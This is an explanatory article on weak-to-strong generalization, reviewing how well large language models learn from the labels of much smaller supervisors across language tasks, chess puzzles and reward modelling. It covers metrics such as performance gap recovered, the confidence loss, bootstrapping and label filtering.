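# When the smallest language models supervise larger ones: where weak-to-strong gains shrink or vanish

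## The experiment and how its gains are measured

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large language model learns a task from the imperfect answers of a much smaller model and ends up better at the task than the smaller model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI set up the standard experiment as a stand-in for a problem they could not study directly. Developers steer language models largely through human judgements of their outputs, but people may be unable to judge the work of systems far more capable than themselves, such as a million lines of complicated code. Having a small model supervise a large one reproduces that imbalance at a scale researchers can measure.

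The usual explanation for the gain is that pretraining, the initial training on very large amounts of text, has already given the large model most of what the task requires, so the small model's answers only need to indicate which task is meant. But the large model could just as conceivably use its ample capacity to copy the small model's mistakes as well. If it copied every answer, it would be exactly as good as its supervisor. With the smallest supervisors, how much of the gain remains depends heavily on the task. Burns and colleagues still found a clear gain on language tasks but almost none on chess puzzles.

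### Three models and a divided dataset

The experiment needs three pretrained models and a task with known correct answers. Researchers finetune each model, which means they train it further on examples of the task.

The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model finetuned on correct answers, called true labels. It then predicts answers for examples it has not seen, and these predictions are the weak labels. The student is a larger pretrained model finetuned on the weak labels alone. For comparison, researchers finetune another copy of the large model on true labels, and its performance is the ceiling. Burns and colleagues intend the ceiling to represent everything the large model can do on the task.

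The supervisor must not label the examples it trained on, because it may have memorised their answers, and its labels would then overstate its real ability. Burns and colleagues therefore split each language dataset in half. They train the supervisor on one half, with true labels, and it then labels the other half for the student. Items that share a question or a premise stay in the same half so that no answers leak across. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) follows the same procedure with at most 20,000 examples per task. All three models are graded on a separate test set with true labels. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, sets aside a further portion with only weak labels and uses it to decide when to stop training the student. Stopping when the student performs best on true labels would give it help that the experiment is supposed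 to withhold.

Most of the language tasks are yes-or-no questions, some of them converted from other formats. For example, one science quiz question asks which disease occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. The converted item adds a proposed answer, "cancer", which the model classifies as correct or incorrect. Another item pairs the same question with a wrong answer. For each item, the supervisor outputs a probability, which Burns and colleagues give to the student as a soft label. A hard label keeps only the more likely answer. The choice matters most for poor supervisors. If a supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.51 for one item and 0.99 for another, both items get the same hard label, which doesn't show the student that the first was close to a coin toss.

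For chess puzzles, the student receives hard labels instead. The supervisor takes the moves that led to a position as input and outputs a single next move, which becomes the label. Burns and colleagues used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for it to label, and 5,000 for testing. In reward modelling, a model learns to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The supervisor scores both responses and the difference between the scores is converted into a probability, so the labels are soft again.

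In the basic version of the experiment, naive finetuning, the student trains on the weak labels with ordinary cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the student's probabilities match the labels exactly. This procedure does not reward the student for doing better than its supervisor. Any gain comes from the student learning the task better than it learns the supervisor's errors.

### What "GPT-2-level" means

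OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the study, describes a "GPT‑2‑level model" supervising GPT-4. This supervisor is a member of the GPT-4 family with far less pretraining compute than GPT-4 itself, not the GPT-2 model that OpenAI released in 2019. Burns and colleagues drew all their models from this family, a series that shares GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data and spans seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. They state in a footnote that the series does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

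Later studies use the real GPT-2. Lang and colleagues have it supervise Qwen-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters. *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, reports results from running OpenAI's published code with GPT-2 as the supervisor and the somewhat larger GPT-2-medium as the student. The supervisor scored 65.0%, the student 65.5% and the ceiling 69.9%.

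A result for a "GPT-2-level" supervisor may not hold for GPT-2 itself. The small and large models of the GPT-4 family learned from the same pretraining data, whereas GPT-2 and Qwen-14B did not. Shared data could plausibly affect which mistakes a supervisor and the larger model it supervises have in common.

### Absolute gain and performance gap recovered

The simplest measure of success is the absolute gain, the student's performance minus the supervisor's, in percentage points. Burns and colleagues mainly report a ratio, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

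PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1, or 100%, means it has reached the ceiling. The ratio lets researchers compare tasks that leave different amounts of room for improvement. It is still the standard measure. For example, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project at the AI company Anthropic, to score AI agents working on the weak-to-strong problem.

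The two measures can give very different impressions of the same result, as three invented cases illustrate.

| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Absolute gain | PGR | Value of one accuracy point in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62% | 90% | 7 points | 20% | 2.9 points |
| 52% | 53% | 90% | 1 point | 2.6% | 2.6 points |
| 91% | 92% | 94% | 1 point | 33% | 33 points |

If the supervisor scores 55% and the ceiling is 90%, the gap is 35 points. A PGR of 20% means the student recovers a fifth of that gap, or 7 points, and scores 62%. If guessing would score 50%, even this modest PGR more than doubles the margin over guessing, from the supervisor's 5 points to the student's 12.

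With a supervisor at 52% and a student at 53%, the PGR is under 3%, and it is doubtful that there is any gain. A test set is a sample of possible questions, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score made up of right and wrong answers as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 53% on 1,000 questions, this is about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the one-point gain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point with 100 true-or-false questions, on which a model with 52 correct answers is not reliably better than one with 50 because the number correct has a standard deviation of 5.

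The gain is a difference between two scores, and its error is smaller because student and supervisor answer the same questions. If they took separate tests, the error would be about 2.2 points. On a shared test some of the luck cancels out, and Wang finds that for many benchmarks the error of the difference is roughly that of one model's score, so again about 1.6 points. It can be smaller in weak-to-strong experiments, where the student has learned from the supervisor's answers. If the two agree on 90% of the questions in a yes-or-no task, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives an error of about 1 point, which still leaves a one-point gain indistinguishable from luck. At Wang's typical level of noise, establishing a one-point gain with the usual 95% confidence would take about 9,600 test questions.

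The case with a supervisor at 91% and a ceiling at 94% has the opposite problem, because PGR magnifies small differences in accuracy. The gap is only 3 points, so a one-point change in the student's accuracy, whether real or noise, moves PGR by 33 points. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 92% is almost 0.9 points, or close to 29 points of PGR. The ceiling is uncertain as well. If it were 93% on another test set, the PGR of a student at 92% would rise from 33% to 50%. The same effect appears with a wider gap in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), where a margin of 0.9 points in the student's accuracy becomes a margin of 4.2 points in its PGR.

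PGR can also exceed 100% or be negative. It exceeds 100% when the student outscores the ceiling, which is possible because the ceiling is only another finetuned model. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a PGR of 119.5% in a mathematics experiment where the supervisor scored 11.4%, the ceiling 19.6% and a student trained on filtered labels 21.2%. PGR is negative when the student scores below its supervisor. If the supervisor outscores the ceiling, the ratio is meaningless, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid.

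For similar reasons, some researchers prefer simpler measures. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) mostly reports test accuracy, on the grounds that differences in PGR between supervisors offered no meaningful insight. PGR is still useful when the gap is wide and the test set is large, provided the three accuracies appear next to it.

Neither measure can be computed without true labels, which limits how closely the experiment resembles the situation it imitates. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse a simplified student, a linear model trained to minimise squared error. They construct two situations with the same supervisor and identical unlabelled data. A student trained on the supervisor's labels outperforms the supervisor in one situation but does worse in the other, and the two can be told apart only with true labels. Li and Cai also prove that beating the supervisor does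 not imply matching the large model trained on true labels, or vice versa.

### Outcomes that can all pass for a collapse

A report that weak-to-strong generalization "collapses" with tiny supervisors might refer to a PGR near zero, an absolute gain near zero, or a student that does worse than some model it should beat. These outcomes often occur together, but they do not have to.

A real gain can have a PGR near zero if the gap is wide and the test set large. If the supervisor scores 50%, the student 52% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is only 5%, but with 10,000 test questions the two-point gain is well outside the sampling error. An absolute gain near zero can also have a high PGR when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling, as in the 91% case. Both measures were small when Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.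 GPT-2 scored 64.9% and the student 65.9%, against a ceiling of 89.9%, which is an absolute gain of one point and a PGR of 3.9%.

PGR is negative when the student ends up less accurate than the supervisor that labeled its training data. In the same BoolQ experiment, Lang and colleagues also tried the confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagree with the weak labels. The student's accuracy dropped to 62.2%, nearly three points below GPT-2's, for a PGR of −10.8%.

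Neither PGR nor absolute gain shows whether a student ends below its own starting point. A large pretrained model can often perform a task zero-shot, meaning from a prompt alone, without finetuning on the task. Suppose a model scores 70% zero-shot, and training on labels from a supervisor that scores 55% brings it to 62%. With a ceiling of 90%, the absolute gain is 7 points and the PGR is 20%, even though training lowered the model's score by 8 points. Burns and colleagues observed such losses in chess, where some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model had done zero-shot. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes a similar loss on a task in which the model adopts a persona. Naive finetuning made the model's answers substantially less accurate than the original model's, and the loss grew as the weak labels got worse.

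*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring the student's gain over its own initial accuracy instead of over the supervisor's. This is arguably the more practical comparison when the supervisor is very poor. Someone who already has the large model wants to know whether the weak labels are worth using, and outscoring a supervisor with 52% accuracy is little evidence that they are.

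### Small supervisors and near-chance supervisors

A supervisor's accuracy depends on both the model and the task, so even a very small model can be an accurate supervisor on some tasks. EleutherAI's half-billion-parameter supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, scored above 0.999 out of 1 on four of 25 datasets, on a measure of how well a model ranks correct items above incorrect ones. The gain disappeared on those four because the labels were nearly perfect. The student and the ceiling did equally well, which left no gap to recover, so EleutherAI excluded those datasets from its further results.

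GPT-2 is smaller still, and it too can be well above chance. Lang and colleagues report that it reaches 64.7% on a version of the science quiz SciQ with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A near-chance supervisor is one whose accuracy is only slightly above guessing, whatever its size. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a labeller would score 52% by knowing the answers to 4% of the items and tossing a coin for the rest. To score 65%, it would need to know 30% of the answers. No agreed threshold separates near-chance supervisors from those well above chance, but labels that are 65% accurate contain several times as much to learn from as labels that are 52% accurate.

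Published experiments include fewer near-chance supervisors than their model sizes might suggest, partly by design. Wen and colleagues chose a chat version of the same half-billion-parameter Qwen model as their supervisor because it did better than random on their tasks and was still much weaker than the student. This choice is sensible for testing new training methods, but it leaves near-chance supervision untested.

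Whether a score is near chance depends on the guessing level, the score a model would get by guessing. Burns and colleagues balance the two classes in their language test sets, so guessing scores 50% on each. Without balancing, a model that always gave the more common answer would score that answer's share of the data, so a score of 60% could reflect no ability at all. Preference pairs also have a guessing level of 50%, because one of the two responses is the preferred one.

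Chess move prediction has no such floor, because the number of legal moves changes from puzzle to puzzle and a model that writes its move as text can also produce an illegal one. A typical position allows a few dozen legal moves, so random play would find the best move only a few percent of the time. A supervisor that finds it in one puzzle out of ten is clearly better than chance, even though nine out of ten of its labels are wrong. On a balanced yes-or-no task, random guessing gets half the labels right, so low accuracy in chess cannot be compared directly with low accuracy on the language tasks.

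## OpenAI's experiments on language tasks and chess puzzles

Most later work on weak-to-strong generalization starts from results Burns and colleagues published in December 2023. Their supervisor models were trained with about a ten-millionth to a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and their largest student model was GPT-4.

### Language tasks

The 22 language datasets are public benchmarks covering reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning, ethics, grammar, sentiment and other subjects. Burns and colleagues balanced the classes by keeping equal numbers of right and wrong answers when they converted multiple-choice questions. If one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples until the two classes were equal.

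The researchers replaced each text-generating model's output layer with one that produces two scores, so that the model could classify. They trained each model for two passes over its data, but stopped sooner if its accuracy on held-out weak labels showed that was better. They tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, without using GPT-4 or the other datasets.

With naive finetuning, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. Performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with both supervisor size and student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size is surprising because a larger student has a higher ceiling, which widens the gap to the supervisor. PGR rises only if the absolute gain grows by a larger proportion than the gap.

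Burns and colleagues give two figures for how much of the performance gap GPT-4 recovers when a tiny model supervises it. Their introduction says about half for "a GPT-2-level model", while their section on the confidence loss says naive finetuning recovers about 25% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The figures could both be right, because the supervisors in their plots span six orders of magnitude of compute and performance gap recovered (PGR) rises with supervisor size. The 25% would then apply to the smallest supervisor, and the 50% to a somewhat larger model that still counts as GPT-2-level.

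This reading is somewhat uncertain because Burns and colleagues report the same result for the confidence loss, nearly 80%, with both descriptions of the supervisor. Their other remarks about the naive baseline favour the lower figure. In a February 2024 talk, they put the baseline at "like 30%", and a figure caption in the study gives around 20%. For the smallest supervisors, 20% to 30% is the safer estimate.

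The talk also gives approximate accuracies, which the study mostly shows as curves. The GPT-2-level supervisor scored about 62%, and GPT-4 trained on true labels scored about 90%. On that 28-point gap, a PGR of 25% would bring the student to 69%, and a PGR of 50% to 76%. The conversion is rough because the published PGR is a median over tasks. Still, the 62% figure suggests that the typical supervisor of this kind, though tiny, was not near chance.

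The PGR on a single dataset can be far from the median. If the median is 25%, half of the 22 datasets have a PGR of 25% or less. Burns and colleagues give a favourable example, a dataset on which the supervisor scored around 60% and GPT-4, trained with the confidence loss, reached almost 90%. The least favourable datasets show inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones even when trained on true labels. On those datasets the ceiling falls as the student grows, so a low PGR may reflect the task more than the supervisor.

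Burns and colleagues replaced the names of these datasets with numbers in a random order, for confidentiality, so readers can see that the results vary but can't check whether, say, they are better on science questions than on ethical judgements. The text also doesn't list the supervisor's accuracy on each dataset, which makes it hard to identify the tasks on which the smallest supervisors were close to 50%.

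Burns and colleagues also tested, on seven of the language tasks, how much the weak labels add to what a large model can already do from a prompt. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes. For the largest models, though, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with finetuning on true labels on many tasks. When the weak supervisor labelled the five examples, prompting did worse than with true labels, but for the largest students it still matched or beat naive finetuning on weak labels. GPT-4 evidently needs very little help to work out what such a task requires, which fits the view that the supervisor only has to indicate the task.

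An experiment with linear probes supports the same view. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, without changing the model. Probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original pretrained models, while full finetuning on true labels reached 82%. When Burns and colleagues first finetuned the models on weak labels and then trained the probe on true labels, the probe reached 78%, clearly better than the weakly trained students' own answers. Finetuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from the activations, even though the students did not always give those answers.

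### Chess puzzles

The chess puzzles come from the website Lichess, with the moves written in standard notation. Some puzzles require a sequence of moves, but only the first move counts. Each puzzle has a difficulty rating based on how well human players do on it. In one easy example, rated 695, the answer is a queen capture that gives check.

On the chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and accuracy stayed almost flat as the students grew. PGR was much higher with larger supervisors and could exceed 40% when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on language tasks.

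PGR can fall even when larger students solve as many puzzles as smaller ones, because the larger students have higher ceilings. If a supervisor solves 10% of the puzzles and every student it trains solves 12%, a student with a ceiling of 30% has a PGR of 10%, and one with a ceiling of 80% has a PGR of 3%. However, Burns and colleagues note that the accuracy curves bend downwards and may show inverse scaling, in which case the largest students would also be less accurate.

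The weak labels look worse when compared with zero-shot performance. GPT-4's pretraining data contained chess games in the same notation, from players rated 1800 or higher, so the models could already propose sensible moves without training on puzzles. The moves in those games are not always the best ones, but zero-shot accuracy still improved with model size. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up below the same model's zero-shot accuracy. This follows almost directly from the flat curves. If students of every size stay near a tiny supervisor's accuracy while zero-shot accuracy keeps rising with size, then students beyond some size would have done better without finetuning.

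In chess, as on the language tasks, larger students agreed with the supervisor less often. Where accuracy stayed flat, larger students therefore departed from the supervisor's moves more often without finding more correct moves overall. A chess student that rejects a bad move can still choose another bad one, whereas a student that disagrees with a wrong label in a yes-or-no task must be right.

### Why the two settings might differ

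The chess experiment differs from the language experiments in several ways at once.

| Feature | Language tasks | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | One of two classes | A move written as text, with one correct answer |
| Weak labels | Probabilities (soft) | The supervisor's most likely move (hard) |
| Training | Two passes, with early stopping on weak labels | Five passes, no early stopping |
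| Related pretraining data | Probably similar questions, in varied forms | Games in the same notation as the puzzles |

Burns and colleagues report no experiment that changes one of these features while holding the others fixed, so the cause of the contrast is still unknown. Some of their other results, though, limit what each feature can explain.

Finetuning can bring out chess ability in models that have to write their answers and have already seen chess games, at least when the labels are correct. Burns and colleagues finetuned models only on easy puzzles with true labels, using those rated below a cutoff that they varied from 800 to 1300. The models generally beat their zero-shot accuracy on the full test set, but on the hardest puzzles, rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as before or slightly worse.

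The effect of early stopping seems too small to explain the difference. On language tasks, stopping according to the weak labels raised PGR by roughly 5 points compared with training to the end. It could matter more in chess, where the models trained for five passes instead of two, but OpenAI doesn't report trying it there. Soft labels and a two-way choice don't guarantee success, because reward modelling has both and still recovered only about 10% of the gap.

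*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a later study of open models, also tested hard labels by having small models label Lichess puzzles with single moves. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, found the correct move in only 6.9% of puzzles. The table shows the accuracy of larger students after naive finetuning, after training on only the supervisor's most confident labels, and after training on the same number of true labels. PGR is calculated from these accuracies for naive finetuning.

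| Supervisor (accuracy) | Student | Naive finetuning | Most confident labels | True labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 23.0% | 94% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 36.9% | 36.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 89% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 39.9% | 95% |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 39.9% | 52.9% | 35% |
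| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 40.7% | 54.5% | 38% |

These results are very different from OpenAI's. Over 90% of Qwen3-0.6B's labels were wrong, yet the 14-billion-parameter student solved over five times as many puzzles as its supervisor. As in OpenAI's experiment, the answers were written moves and the labels were hard, so neither feature is enough to make the gain vanish, and neither is low supervisor accuracy. OLMo2-1B was four times as accurate as Qwen3-0.6B, but its students recovered a much smaller share of the gap.

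The discrepancy may come from the students' starting points. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' evaluation, every model scored 0.0% before finetuning. A student could therefore learn the answer format even from wrong moves, then draw on chess knowledge from pretraining. OpenAI's models already answered in the right format and scored well zero-shot, so weak labels were less useful to them and more likely to lower their accuracy. No one has yet tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments also differ in model family, finetuning method and number of training puzzles.

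### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues define the confidence loss, which lets the student hold on to its own answers, as

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), s(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to example x is yes, w(x) is the weak label, and s(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, and α sets the weight of the student's own prediction. The half of each batch with the highest probabilities is rounded to 1 and the rest to 0, which assumes that the classes are balanced.

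Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, minimizing this loss is the same as training the student on a single blended target, (1 − α) · w(x) + α · s(x). Suppose the weak label gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Naive finetuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75 and the student's prediction rounded to 1, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident.

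Burns and colleagues raised α steadily over the first fifth of training, from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The schedule matters because the student may not have learned what the task is at the start. While α is below 0.5, a confident weak label can still move the target to the opposite side from the student's own prediction. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of training, and from then on no weak label can do this, however confident it is. The supervisor influences the student mostly in this early phase, and afterwards training largely reinforces the student's existing predictions.

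On language tasks, the method raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. If the supervisor's accuracy were 62% and the student's ceiling 90%, that would be a rise from 69% to about 84% accuracy. On many datasets the student recovered almost all of the gap. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performs between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, as intended.

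The loss can only help if the student's own predictions are worth reinforcing. If the student has learned the wrong task, or is barely more capable than its supervisor, the loss makes it more confident in its errors. This fits the cases where the method failed. It did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students, and gave little or no benefit when student and supervisor were close in size. In their talk, Burns and colleagues said it did harm on two or three of the 22 datasets, mostly ones where performance behaved oddly even with true labels. It also failed to help reward models. A large difference in size is not always enough to make it work, as Lang and colleagues found on BoolQ, where a Qwen-14B student ended below GPT-2.

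Burns and colleagues also tried other ways of encouraging confidence. Terms that only push the student's probabilities away from 0.5 generally did less well in finetuning than the main method. A target proportional to the product of the student's and supervisor's probabilities beat naive finetuning on two language tasks, though by less than the main method. This target treats each example separately and doesn't require splitting a batch into equal halves, so it might be easier to adapt to tasks with written answers, such as chess.

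### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

In chess, Burns and colleagues tried to avoid the large gap between supervisor and student by using intermediate models. If a tiny supervisor can teach a slightly larger model but not GPT-4, the slightly larger model can supervise the next size up. The original supervisor labeled puzzles for a first intermediate model, which trained on them and then labeled new puzzles for a second, which did the same for the final student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles, so the final student trained on as many examples as it would have if the original supervisor had taught it directly, but the whole process used three times as many.

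A hypothetical example shows why this could work. Suppose the supervisor solves 10% of the puzzles, and the three larger models have ceilings of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the largest model learns directly from the supervisor and recovers 5% of the gap, it reaches 13%. If each model instead trains the next larger one, and each step recovers 40% of the gap, the first intermediate model reaches 18%, the second about 31% and the largest about 46%.

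Under naive finetuning, accuracy flattened as the size gap between supervisor and student grew, whereas with bootstrapping it kept rising with student size. PGR improved most for the larger students. The bootstrapped chess students wrote their answers, trained on hard labels and had no early stopping, just like the naive ones, so those features alone cannot reduce the gain to zero, and the size gap must also matter.

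In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping produced only small improvements on language tasks and none for reward models. Burns and colleagues conjecture that the method helps only where PGR falls as the difference in size grows. On language tasks PGR tends to rise with the size of the student, so a single large step may do as well as several small ones. For example, a supervisor might score 60% and three larger models might have ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%. If each small step recovers 20% of its gap and a single large step recovers 50%, bootstrapping reaches about 70% and the single step reaches 75%.

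Two studies from 2026 suggest that the benefit of bootstrapping depends on how the student learns. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found a modest advantage. A chain of naive finetuning that started from Qwen3-0.6B raised the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 27.0% to 30.1%, but the 14-billion-parameter student's only from 38.1% to 39.1%. Direct training had already brought the largest student close to its ceiling, so a chain could add little.

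Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in mathematics in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. In their method, the larger student writes its own solutions, and a smaller expert, first trained in mathematics through reinforcement learning, scores them token by token. Every student that learned through a chain of intermediate teachers peaked below a student of the same size that learned directly from the smallest expert, even though the intermediate teachers were more accurate than that expert. They also found that, of two teachers with the same accuracy, the smaller one taught better, so a chain may produce a more accurate supervisor that is no more useful. Their method does not use fixed weak labels, so the finding does not contradict OpenAI's chess result, but it suggests that bootstrapping helps only under particular conditions.

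Burns and colleagues also raise the possibility that bootstrapping may cause model collapse, in which models degrade over generations because each learns from the output of the last. They leave this question to future work.

### Keeping only the most confident labels

If a supervisor's more confident labels are more often correct, a student could train on those alone. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class with the highest supervisor confidence. On both language tasks and chess puzzles, this helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping when accuracy reached about 70% to 80%.

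The supervisors' confidence was mostly well calibrated, meaning that labels given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time, so the filter did select better labels. But it also discarded at least four fifths of the data, and the examples a small model is sure about are likely to be the easy ones. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on true labels for easy examples only, and the models generally scored lower than after training on the same number of examples of mixed difficulty. When labels are 60% accurate, the benefit of removing errors apparently outweighs this loss, but at 75% there are fewer errors to remove and the loss is much the same.

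None of the supervisors for which the filter helped was near chance, and there is a limit to how much it could help one that was. If a supervisor is 52% accurate on a balanced yes-or-no task, the best case for a filter is that its most confident tenth of labels is better than chance and the rest are at chance. That tenth would still be only 70% accurate. For a supervisor at 60%, the same tenth could in principle be entirely correct. As a supervisor approaches chance, a filter has to become stricter to find reliable labels, which leaves fewer examples to learn from.

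Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that training students on the supervisor's most confident chess moves gave mixed results. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, the 4-billion-parameter student improved by almost ten points, while the 14-billion-parameter student got slightly worse. Filtering moves by the confidence the supervisor stated in words gave worse results than using no filter for three of the four larger students.

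Uzunoğlu and colleagues got better results with a learned filter, a small network trained to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether a move was correct. About 95% of the moves it kept were correct, although the supervisor found the right move in only 6.9% of puzzles. The largest student then reached 44.1%, compared with 39.9% for the same model trained on an equal number of true labels. Smaller students benefited partly because the filter tends to choose easier puzzles, but larger students did not improve when given equally easy puzzles without the cleaner labels. Training the filter also requires puzzles with true labels, which the standard experiment reserves for training the supervisor and measuring results.

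Filtering by confidence has worked less well on other tasks. Wen and colleagues included it among the methods they tuned by hand for judging chat responses, mathematics and code, and most of those methods reached a PGR of only around 20%.

### How far a single laboratory's sweep can go

OpenAI's sweep is well suited to finding trends across model sizes because all the models come from one family. A change in architecture or pretraining data partway through the size range is therefore unlikely to explain why PGR rises on language tasks and falls in chess. Burns and colleagues also held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, which makes the confidence loss result more credible. However, they checked their students against true labels many times along the way, which someone supervising a superhuman model could not do.

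The sweep provides less evidence about which remedies fail. Besides the methods above, Burns and colleagues tried stronger regularization, finetuning only a small set of added parameters, averaging the model's weights over training, rephrasing the inputs, and losses designed for noisy labels. None improved significantly on naive finetuning, but these were preliminary tests without full tuning, so another laboratory might get better results with the same methods.

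It is also unclear how much the students' gains depended on pretraining. Simple science questions like those in SciQ were very likely in the GPT-4 family's pretraining data in some form. If so, the weak labels only had to draw out answers the student had already seen. Burns and colleagues used images to test a case without this advantage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were vision models pretrained without any labels. AlexNet scored 56.6% at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. One student scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7% (a PGR of 58%), and a stronger one scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9% (a PGR of 41%). Weak-to-strong gains therefore do not depend on students having seen the answers in pretraining. However, AlexNet was far above chance, so the experiment does not show whether such students could also learn from very poor labels.

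Outside researchers cannot rerun the original experiments because the models are proprietary and the dataset names are hidden, so they can only test whether the findings hold for other models. EleutherAI found consistent gains on 21 language datasets with open models, which supports the basic result. But of the modifications it tried, only a variant of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement, much less than the jump to nearly 80% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

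## Reward models trained on a small model's preferences

Of the three tasks in OpenAI's study, reward modelling is the closest to how developers train assistants such as ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The assistant then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues skipped this last step and measured only how often the reward model picked the response people preferred. Students gained little on this task, with larger supervisors as well as the smallest ones.

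### From two scores to a preference

A reward model reads a conversation and one possible response, and outputs a single number, the score. To compare two responses, it scores each of them separately and converts the difference into a probability:

p = σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores and p is the probability that people prefer the second response. Scores of 0.4 and 1.2 give a probability of 0.69, and equal scores give 0.5. p depends only on the difference between the scores, so 5.4 and 6.2 would also give 0.69.

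The student receives the weak supervisor's probability as a soft label, and training pulls its score difference towards the supervisor's. A label of 0.69 for a pair in which people preferred the first response therefore pulls the student towards the wrong answer.

Because the supervisor scores each response on its own, any bias in its scores affects every pair it labels. For example, a supervisor that gives higher scores to longer responses will tend to mislabel pairs in which people preferred the shorter one. Such pairs are common. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs in a helpfulness dataset, but in only 34% of pairs in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. Always choosing the shorter response would therefore be correct for up to 66% of RAIL pairs. A very small model could score well above chance on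 RAIL by following this rule, which has nothing to do with harm, and a student could easily learn it from the model's labels.

### The ChatGPT preference data

Burns and colleagues used a private mixture of the datasets that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each item contains a conversation ending with a user's message, two responses, and a record of which response a human labeller preferred. As on the language tasks, the weak supervisor trained on one half of the data and labelled the other. All models trained for one pass over their data, without early stopping.

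With naive finetuning, students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling. This share (PGR) almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student had only moderately more compute than its supervisor. In chess, small differences in size gave much better results. The weak gains in reward modelling therefore can't be mainly due to tiny supervisors. The poor results with small differences in size also fit the finding that bootstrapping failed on this task, since it relies on small steps.

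A PGR of 10% is a gain of only one point if the ceiling is ten points above the supervisor. As on the other tasks, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, but the extra disagreement barely improved their accuracy. With only two possible answers, each disagreement either corrects an error or introduces one. A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 15% of pairs and gains one point has corrected errors on 8% of pairs and introduced them on 7%, so it is right in just over half of the disagreements.

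### Overfitting within a single pass

Burns and colleagues also tracked the students' accuracy on true labels during training. Accuracy typically rose until the end when supervisor and student were close in size, but when they were far apart, it often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the first pass through the training data.

The student can learn how the supervisor tends to go wrong, because the supervisor's errors follow patterns that recur in new pairs. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples. During a first pass every example is new, so memorising earlier ones can't raise the student's score on later ones. Early in training, the student mostly learns from the weak labels what the task is. Later, it increasingly learns to predict the supervisor's answers instead of people's preferences. With unlimited data,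 naive finetuning should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

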